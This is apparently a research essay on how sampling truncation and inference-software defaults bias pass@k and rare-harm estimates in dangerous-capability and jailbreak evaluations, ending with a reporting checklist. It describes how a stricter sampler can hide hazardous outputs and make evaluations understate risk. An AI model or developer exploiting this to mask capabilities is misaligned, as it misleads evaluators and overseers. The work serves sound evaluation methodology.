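Part of the decline under heavy truncation may come from the model making fewer different guesses rather than from a loss of ability. Each question has 15 options, so a blind guesser would be right 6.7% of the time and would succeed within 16 attempts on 67% of questions. Plain sampling scored 6.6% on single attempts and 57% within 16. If truncation makes a model repeat one wrong option, the model can't guess correctly on a later attempt. In a capture-the-flag task, random variation would rarely produce the secret string. The experiment is therefore good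 evidence that truncation can reverse the ranking of two settings as k grows, but its percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect on hazardous tasks.

The result was weaker for a second model, Mistral 7B Instruct. Min-p at 0.0056 and temperature 2 was compared with plain sampling at the best temperature for each number of attempts. Min-p led by 53% to 47% at 16 attempts and by 92% to 90% at 256. At 1,024 attempts it scored 97.1% against 98.0%, a difference too small to establish which was better. Because the temperature differs as well as the truncation, the comparison is more relevant to finding the best configuration for an evaluation than to measuring the bias relative to plain sampling at the same temperature.

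These effects may not show up at small k. In their work on truncated decoding trees, Li and colleagues report scores for a half-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With two attempts, min-p at 0.1 solved 32.9%, compared with 31.1% for plain sampling at temperature 0.6 and 18.3% at temperature 1. The 1.8-point lead over temperature 0.6 is a difference of only three problems. With eight attempts, min-p solved 46.3%, which was behind plain sampling at temperature 0.6 (48.2%) but still far ahead of temperature 1 (33.5%). The choice of reference temperature therefore matters as much as the number of attempts.

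### A zero from truncated runs

An evaluator who sees ten thousand failures and no successes might use the earlier upper limit of 3 in 10,000 to calculate that a thousand attempts have at most a 26% chance of producing at least one success. The true chance can be much higher under a different sampler. In the earlier refusal case, the success rate is zero with top-p at 0.95 but 0.11% with plain sampling, which gives a thousand attempts about a 67% chance of at least one success.

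Adding more runs with truncated sampling makes this error worse. After 100,000 failures, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 3%, while the probability under plain sampling is still 67%. The limit falls because the added runs provide more evidence about the truncated distribution, which differs from the one used in plain sampling.

Li and colleagues treat truncated sampling as a walk through a pruned tree, in which each branch is a token that the truncation rule kept. Their method visits distinct endings of that tree instead of drawing the same ones repeatedly. With the min-p tree above, this raised the share of problems solved within eight answers from 46.3% to 53.0%. Answers found this way aren't independent attempts, so the pass@k formula doesn't apply to them. A search that visited every ending would still find only answers that truncated sampling can produce. If it found no solution,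 we would know that the success rate under truncation is zero, but the branches that truncation removed could still contain solutions.

### Forecasts across many attempts

A developer may want to know how often a failure will occur in far more queries than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They define the aggregate risk over n different queries as

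aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk across many queries is pass@k with a different prompt for each attempt. If each of 100,000 independent queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a hazardous output, the chance of at least one such output is about 63%.

The most dangerous queries may not appear in a small test, so the method extrapolates from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. It assumes that −ln p, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query, falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred typically has p = 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in a thousand has p = 10⁻⁶. Then −ln p falls from 18.4 to 13.8, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives a predicted p of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for ten thousand queries and 4 × 10⁻⁴ for a hundred thousand.

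Jones and colleagues tested this with automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, calculated from token probabilities. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

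The aggregate-risk forecasts assume one answer per query at temperature 1. If a product truncates the token distribution, each query's probability for the target sentence either becomes zero or rises, and the riskiest queries under plain sampling may no longer be the riskiest. The method also can't use queries with zero probability, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. To forecast for such a product, an evaluator would first have to apply the truncation rule to the token probabilities.

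Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that counted answers containing a key term, since many different sentences can convey the same instructions. They sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, and 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced a success.

*Efficient prediction of pass@k scaling in large language models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of predicting pass@k. Any such prediction depends on how many tasks have success rates close to zero, because those tasks determine how quickly the average failure rate falls at large k. Truncation can reduce some of these success rates to exactly zero. In the two-task example, a curve fitted to truncated results would level off and predict 50% for a thousand attempts, although plain sampling would almost always solve both tasks in that many. A prediction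 from truncated runs can therefore be accurate for the truncated sampler but far too low for another.

### Comparing a trained model with its base model

Researchers also use large values of k to argue about what training adds to a model. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and drew conclusions about the limits of the trained models' capabilities. In such comparisons, if the trained model scores higher at k = 1 and the base model scores higher at large k, training may have made familiar solutions more frequent at the expense of rarer ones.

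The fixed-task result applies to comparisons between two models as well as between two decoder settings. If the base model's average pass@k overtakes the trained model's as k grows, the base model must already be more likely to succeed on a single attempt at some questions. It is hard to tell whether the trained model has lost those solutions or the decoder has removed them.

Suppose only an unusual first step can solve a question, and an answer that takes it passes half the time. The base model takes that step with probability 0.10 and the trained model with probability 0.02. Otherwise, each takes one standard step that always fails. With 256 attempts at temperature 1 and no truncation, the base model is almost certain to succeed at least once, and the trained model has a 92% chance. Top-p at 0.95 keeps both steps for the base model, because the standard step has a probability of 0.90. It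 keeps only the standard step for the trained model, because that step has a probability of 0.98. The trained model's pass@256 falls from 92% to zero, although both models used the same truncation rule.

Lowering the temperature to 0.6 shrinks the base model's probability for the unusual step from 0.10 to about 0.025, so top-p at 0.95 removes the step for both models and neither ever succeeds. Truncation could also narrow the trained model's lead at k = 1 if the base model produces more of the stray tokens that ruin an answer. Using the same decoder settings for both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, and truncation could create, exaggerate or hide a crossing of their pass@k curves.

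Researchers could test for this by running the earlier check for known solutions on the trained model, using a correct answer that only the base model produced. They could also repeat the comparison under plain sampling. If the gap at large k disappeared, truncation would be the likely cause. If it remained, the trained model would really be less likely to find those solutions. Even then, zero successes in 256 attempts would only put its success rate below about 1.2%.

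## Choosing and reporting sampling settings

An evaluator has to decide what claim a pass rate should support before choosing sampling settings, because the same rate can be right for one claim and badly wrong for another. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend recording this in a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which requests the result should generalise to, and the conditions an attacker works under. Sampling settings and the number of attempts belong among those conditions.

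### Matching the setting to the claim

To estimate the risk from a hosted product, the evaluator should use the product's own sampling settings. A company's chat application and its API may sample differently, so the evaluator has to state which one the claim covers. If API customers can change the temperature or top-p, a claim about the API also has to cover the values they can set.

A low pass rate under one default setting does little to rule out a capability in a model with downloadable weights, because anyone who has the weights can switch truncation off, raise the temperature and sample thousands of answers. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with a model. Experts may change the software's default sampling settings. Novices probably won't, but evaluators shouldn't assume so, because a change can take a single line in a configuration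 file, which a novice can copy from a forum.

Untruncated sampling at a stated temperature, usually 1, is the natural reference for a claim about the model itself, such as a comparison between two versions.

### Arguments for and against each choice

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models against 56 jailbreak techniques, using each developer's suggested sampling settings. They chose these settings because, they said, they normally give better performance and most requests use them. Both reasons matter for a hazard estimate, which should describe a working model as people actually run it.

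Developers recommend sampling settings for ordinary use, where losing a rare answer matters little. These settings differ between models, so a ranking based on them reflects differences in samplers as well as models. A developer could also reduce the measured rate of a rare hazardous answer to zero by recommending a stricter top-p. The weights would be unchanged, and any user could restore the looser setting.

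Plain sampling at temperature 1 avoids this because no developer chooses a cutoff, and evaluators can also reweight its runs to estimate pass rates under truncation. The main objection is that if tail tokens spoil long answers, a user who turns on min-p may get far better results than the score indicates. In La Rosa's tests, one model scored about 11 points higher with min-p than with plain sampling at temperature 1.

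For open-weight models, searching over many sampling settings comes closest to measuring how much a capable user could get out of the model. But the search multiplies the compute required and covers only the settings the evaluator tries. The best setting may also change with the number of attempts, and its measured score will be too high unless the evaluator corrects for having selected it.

For most hazardous-capability evaluations, the best compromise is probably to use most of the budget for plain sampling at temperature 1 and a smaller share for the developer's settings. If a trial run shows that plain sampling produces incoherent text, the shares should be reversed, because failures caused by incoherence are weak evidence of what the model can do. A claim that open weights lack a capability also needs a search.

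### Truncation nobody asked for

An evaluator can truncate without knowing it, because inference software uses defaults for any settings the evaluator leaves out. La Rosa lists the defaults of llama.cpp, a program for running open models on ordinary computers, as top-k 40, top-p 0.95, min-p 0.05 and temperature 0.8. The program applies top-p and min-p before the temperature. An evaluator who sets only the temperature, to 1, is still using all three truncation rules. In the earlier refusal case, these rules would remove the only token that leads to a solution.

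With every request, La Rosa sent a list of sampling steps that specified the one truncation rule to use and whether it ran before or after temperature scaling. The server runs only the steps on that list, so its other defaults had no effect.

Many developers publish a file of suggested sampling values, called a generation configuration, with their weights. According to Modular's documentation, its inference engine looks for each parameter first in the user's request, then in the developer's file, and then in the engine's own defaults. A user who supplies only a temperature therefore still gets the file's top-k. In one extreme case, the file for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, set top-k to 1, which makes decoding greedy at any temperature.

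*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) reports the default sampling settings for three small models in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models; vLLM, an engine for serving them to many users; and Ollama, a desktop program built on llama.cpp.

| Software | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers 4.57 | T = 0.6, top-p 0.90, top-k 50 | T = 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | T = 0.7, top-p 0.80, top-k 20 |
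| Ollama 0.31.1 | T = 0.8, top-p 0.90, top-k 40 | T = 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | T = 0.8, top-p 0.90, top-k 40 |
| vLLM 0.8.5 | T = 1.0, no truncation | T = 1.0, no truncation | T = 1.0, no truncation |

The same Llama weights run under plain sampling in one program and two truncation rules in another. Ollama also applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 to all three models, as Transformers does to Qwen. This penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, so turning off truncation alone wouldn't restore plain sampling.

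Masoudian and colleagues found that scores varied more between inference engines when each used its own defaults than when all used greedy decoding. The defaults also include length limits, from 16 tokens in vLLM to none in Ollama, so the extra variation can't be attributed only to discarding improbable tokens. Even under greedy decoding, Llama's scores differed between Ollama and Transformers by an average of 5.5 points. Copying the sampling settings from one engine to another is therefore not enough to make results comparable.

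Whether vLLM applies the developer's file also depends on the vLLM version. An old code example, vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, explains that the engine ignored the file unless the user set an option to "auto". Later, vLLM began to apply the file when it ran as a server, but not when a script called it directly.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran models in five harnesses, which are programs that give a model its tools and manage its work, for *V3AST-Bench*, a safety benchmark for coding agents. Four of the harnesses send no temperature, so vLLM 0.23.0 filled in the sampling values for the Qwen models the researchers hosted themselves. It used temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 for Qwen3.5-27B, and the same top-p and top-k with temperature 1.0 for Qwen3.8-27B.

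For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, four of the five harnesses used plain sampling at temperature 1.0, while Mini-SWE-agent used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. If Qwen3.5-4B behaves more safely in one harness than another, the cause could be the tools, the prompts or the sampler, and the scores alone can't separate these causes. Feng and colleagues say that they evaluate each model and harness as one system, and they recorded each harness's requests to check what it had sent, so readers can see the problem.

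Inherited truncation is easy to miss in other safety studies as well. In their study of 32 models, Li and colleagues used a top-k of 20 for two Qwen models, with top-p at 0.95 for one and 0.8 for the other. *Mood Matters* (2026), which examines how sentence structure affects models' safety training, lists fallback settings of temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 and top-k 50 for models without recommended values. The temperature and top-p settings leave the model's probabilities unchanged, but the top-k setting discards all but the 50 most probable tokens at every step. The paper's settings table leaves top-k blank for the Llama models, which could mean either no limit or 50, the value Transformers 4.57 supplies when the developer's file gives none.

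Calling the settings "recommended" doesn't tell readers which values were used. *Squeeze Evolve* (2026) gives the model-provided top-p for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as 1, which discards no tokens. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives the recommended top-p for the same model as 0.95.

Open and closed models are hard to compare when they are tested with different sampling settings. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used the recommended settings for open models and greedy decoding for closed models that had no recommended settings. Each model's settings stayed the same across test conditions, so comparisons within one model are sound. But a closed model that answers a harmful request once in 20 plain samples would usually get a perfect refusal score under greedy decoding, while an open model with the same rate might not.

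With hosted models, the evaluator may not be able to find out the sampling settings. The API references of OpenAI and Anthropic gave a default temperature of 1.0 when La Rosa read them in July 2026, but that doesn't show whether the provider also truncates. If a results table lists a setting as "default", readers can tell only that the evaluator didn't send a value for it. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns that the available parameters may differ between models, so an evaluator should check the documentation for the exact model and confirm that changing a value has an effect.

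If an API reports token probabilities before truncation, an evaluator can detect hidden top-p with a simple test. The evaluator chooses a prompt for which the tokens that top-p at 0.95 would remove have a combined probability of 3%, then requests a one-token answer 2,000 times. Without truncation, about 60 of the answers would be one of those tokens. If none are, the provider is almost certainly truncating.

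### A small trial before the main run

Once the evaluator has fixed the reference setting, a small paired comparison can show whether truncation matters for this model and these tasks. The two arms should differ only in truncation, with the same tasks, prompts, temperature, length limit and engine. In the arm without truncation, the evaluator should explicitly turn off every truncation rule. The evaluator then subtracts one pass rate from the other for each task and averages the differences. La Rosa's method of resampling whole tasks, keeping all attempts at a task together, is a good model for calculating the confidence interval.

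Harmless versions of the tasks are useful in the trial. Feng and colleagues pair each risky task with a "capability twin", a harmless task that requires nearly the same work. If truncation raises the pass rate on the twins, it is probably removing tokens that lead to errors. If it changes only the results on the risky tasks, the evaluator should check whether truncation affects refusals.

Evaluators should also log the kept mass at every step of the trial. When the model never passes a task, the pass rate reveals nothing about truncation, but the kept mass still shows where the decoder removed probability. In the refusal case, a single run under top-p would show that the decoder removed 0.5% of the probability at the first token. The evaluator could then force one of the removed tokens and see what the model generates next.

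For short answers, evaluators can sometimes use the log and the range derived earlier to determine whether truncation mattered. If the product of the kept masses along an answer averages 0.98 across truncated runs, truncation can't have changed the success rate by more than 2 percentage points in either direction. That may be precise enough for a task the model passes half the time, but on a task it rarely passes, the entire success rate could be 2% or less.

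Next, the evaluator should read some of the failed outputs, especially those that hit the length limit. La Rosa's two warning signs are that more outputs hit the limit and fewer answers are in the requested form. These signs separated fragile models from robust ones in every run, including runs of four models tested after La Rosa had set the criterion.

Server errors need the same attention. In La Rosa's experiment, llama.cpp occasionally failed on incoherent outputs. One version returned the text with a token count of zero, and a later version returned an error with no text. La Rosa counted both as outputs that had reached the limit. At temperature 1.3, these cases made up 44% of the outputs counted as reaching the limit for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU-Pro. A script that treated them as network faults and retried until it got an answer would have discarded many of the failures under plain sampling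 and hidden part of the truncation bias.

The evaluator can now choose and commit to settings for the main run. Saving the complete requests and outputs is worthwhile because Chouldechova and colleagues found that such comparisons often can't be repaired afterwards without very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because existing logs weren't sufficient.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

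Suppose the true success rates are 22% under plain sampling and 30% under truncation. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the number of independent attempts at each setting is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.22 and p₂ = 0.30, this gives about 470 attempts per setting, or 940 in total. At AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per run, the 940 attempts could use up to 2.35 billion tokens. Feng and colleagues' trials averaged about 100,000 tokens, so 940 of them would use less than 0.1 billion.

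The formula assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same pool. In practice evaluators make several attempts at each task, and truncation may help on some tasks and hurt on others. With J tasks and m attempts per task at each setting, the variance of the average difference is

(τ² + v/m) / J

Here τ is the standard deviation of truncation's true effect across tasks, and v is the average over tasks of s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are a task's two success rates. Suppose τ is 15 percentage points and v is 0.25. The same 8-point difference then requires:

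| Attempts per task at each setting | Tasks | Total attempts at each setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 335 | 335 |
| 10 | 59 | 590 |
| 50 | 34 | 1,700 |

One attempt per task needs fewer than 470 attempts because both settings use the same tasks, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Repeating attempts on the same tasks is less efficient, and with fewer than 28 tasks no number of repeats is enough. On these assumptions, AISI's suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks would give about a 70% chance of detecting the difference with five runs per task at each setting, and more than 80% with ten.

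If the claim is only about the tasks in the suite, variation in the effect between tasks no longer adds uncertainty. About 310 attempts at each setting, divided evenly among the tasks, are then enough.

A trial with 20 tasks and ten attempts per task at each setting would be too small to reliably detect a difference in pass rate of less than about 14 percentage points. Its 95% interval would extend roughly 10 points either side of the estimated difference. An evaluator who finds no significant difference should report that interval instead of concluding that truncation has no effect.

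### Picking the best of several settings

The best of several measured scores is partly luck, as in the dispute over min-p. If an evaluator tries eight settings with 200 attempts each, and every setting has a true success rate of 25%, the highest measured rate will be about 29% on average. With 49 settings, it would be about 32%.

Picking the best setting separately for each task inflates the result far more. With ten attempts per task at each of the eight settings, the best scores would average about 45%, even though no setting has a true success rate above 25% on any task.

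Held-out tasks correct the bias from choosing the setting with the highest score. The evaluator divides the tasks at random, chooses a setting on one part, and reports its score on the other. Luck on the first part can't raise the score on the second, so the reported score will average 25%. Rerunning the original tasks removes only part of the bias. It replaces the lucky samples, but the chosen setting may still suit those tasks better than others of the same kind.

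If there are too few hazardous tasks to set some aside for choosing sampling settings, the evaluator can split the tasks in half, choose settings on each half, test them on the other half and average the two scores. If the halves favour different settings, the average estimates the performance of the selection procedure, not of any one setting.

The inflation distorts comparisons between models, which is a problem even for evaluators who might accept it because they consider overstating a hazard the safer mistake. If a developer tests an old model at one setting and reports the best of eight for its successor, the new model will seem about 4 points more capable even if nothing has changed. If the developer searches for the best setting only with the old model, a new safety measure will seem to work even if it has no effect.

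An attacker who can recognise a success can try several settings and keep whatever works. For that threat, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success across all attempts, reported with the total number of attempts.

### What a run of failures rules out

If an evaluator makes 100 independent attempts at a task and all of them fail, the upper 95% bound is the success rate at which this would happen 5% of the time:

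(1 − s)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so s = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

This is a one-sided bound. The usual two-sided 95% interval ends at 3.6%, so the evaluator should state which bound the report gives. Neither is very reassuring, because at a success rate of 3%, someone who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound applies only to the sampling setting that produced the failures, as the refusal case showed. Spreading the attempts over several tasks also weakens the bound for each task. With ten failures on each of ten tasks, the upper bound is about 3% for the average success rate but about 26% for the rate on any single task. For a task with the refusal case's plain success rate of 0.11%, it would take about 2,700 plain attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

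### What to report

CSIS says that dangerous-capability results should disclose their limitations. Its list of things that change a model's performance leaves out decoder settings, although they take only a few lines to disclose. Publishing them would rarely help an attacker, except perhaps where a search has found the setting that works best on a dangerous task. Masoudian and colleagues ask for the engine, its exact version and the full generation configuration. For a hazardous-capability evaluation, a fuller list would be:

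- the claim the result supports and the reference setting that follows from it
- the exact model version, and the numerical precision of the weights if the evaluator ran them
- the inference engine and its version, and whether it ran as a server or from a script
- the temperature, and the value of every truncation rule, including those switched off
- the order of operations, including where temperature and any repetition penalty come in
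- the source of each value: the evaluator's request, the developer's file, the engine's default, or an unknown provider setting
- the length limit, the share of attempts that reached it, and the treatment of server errors and retries
- the number of tasks, the attempts per task, and how the interval allows for repeated attempts at a task
- how many settings the evaluator tried, and whether the reported score comes from held-out tasks
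- the paired difference between truncated and plain sampling, with its interval
- the average product of the kept masses, or a statement that the provider hides the probabilities
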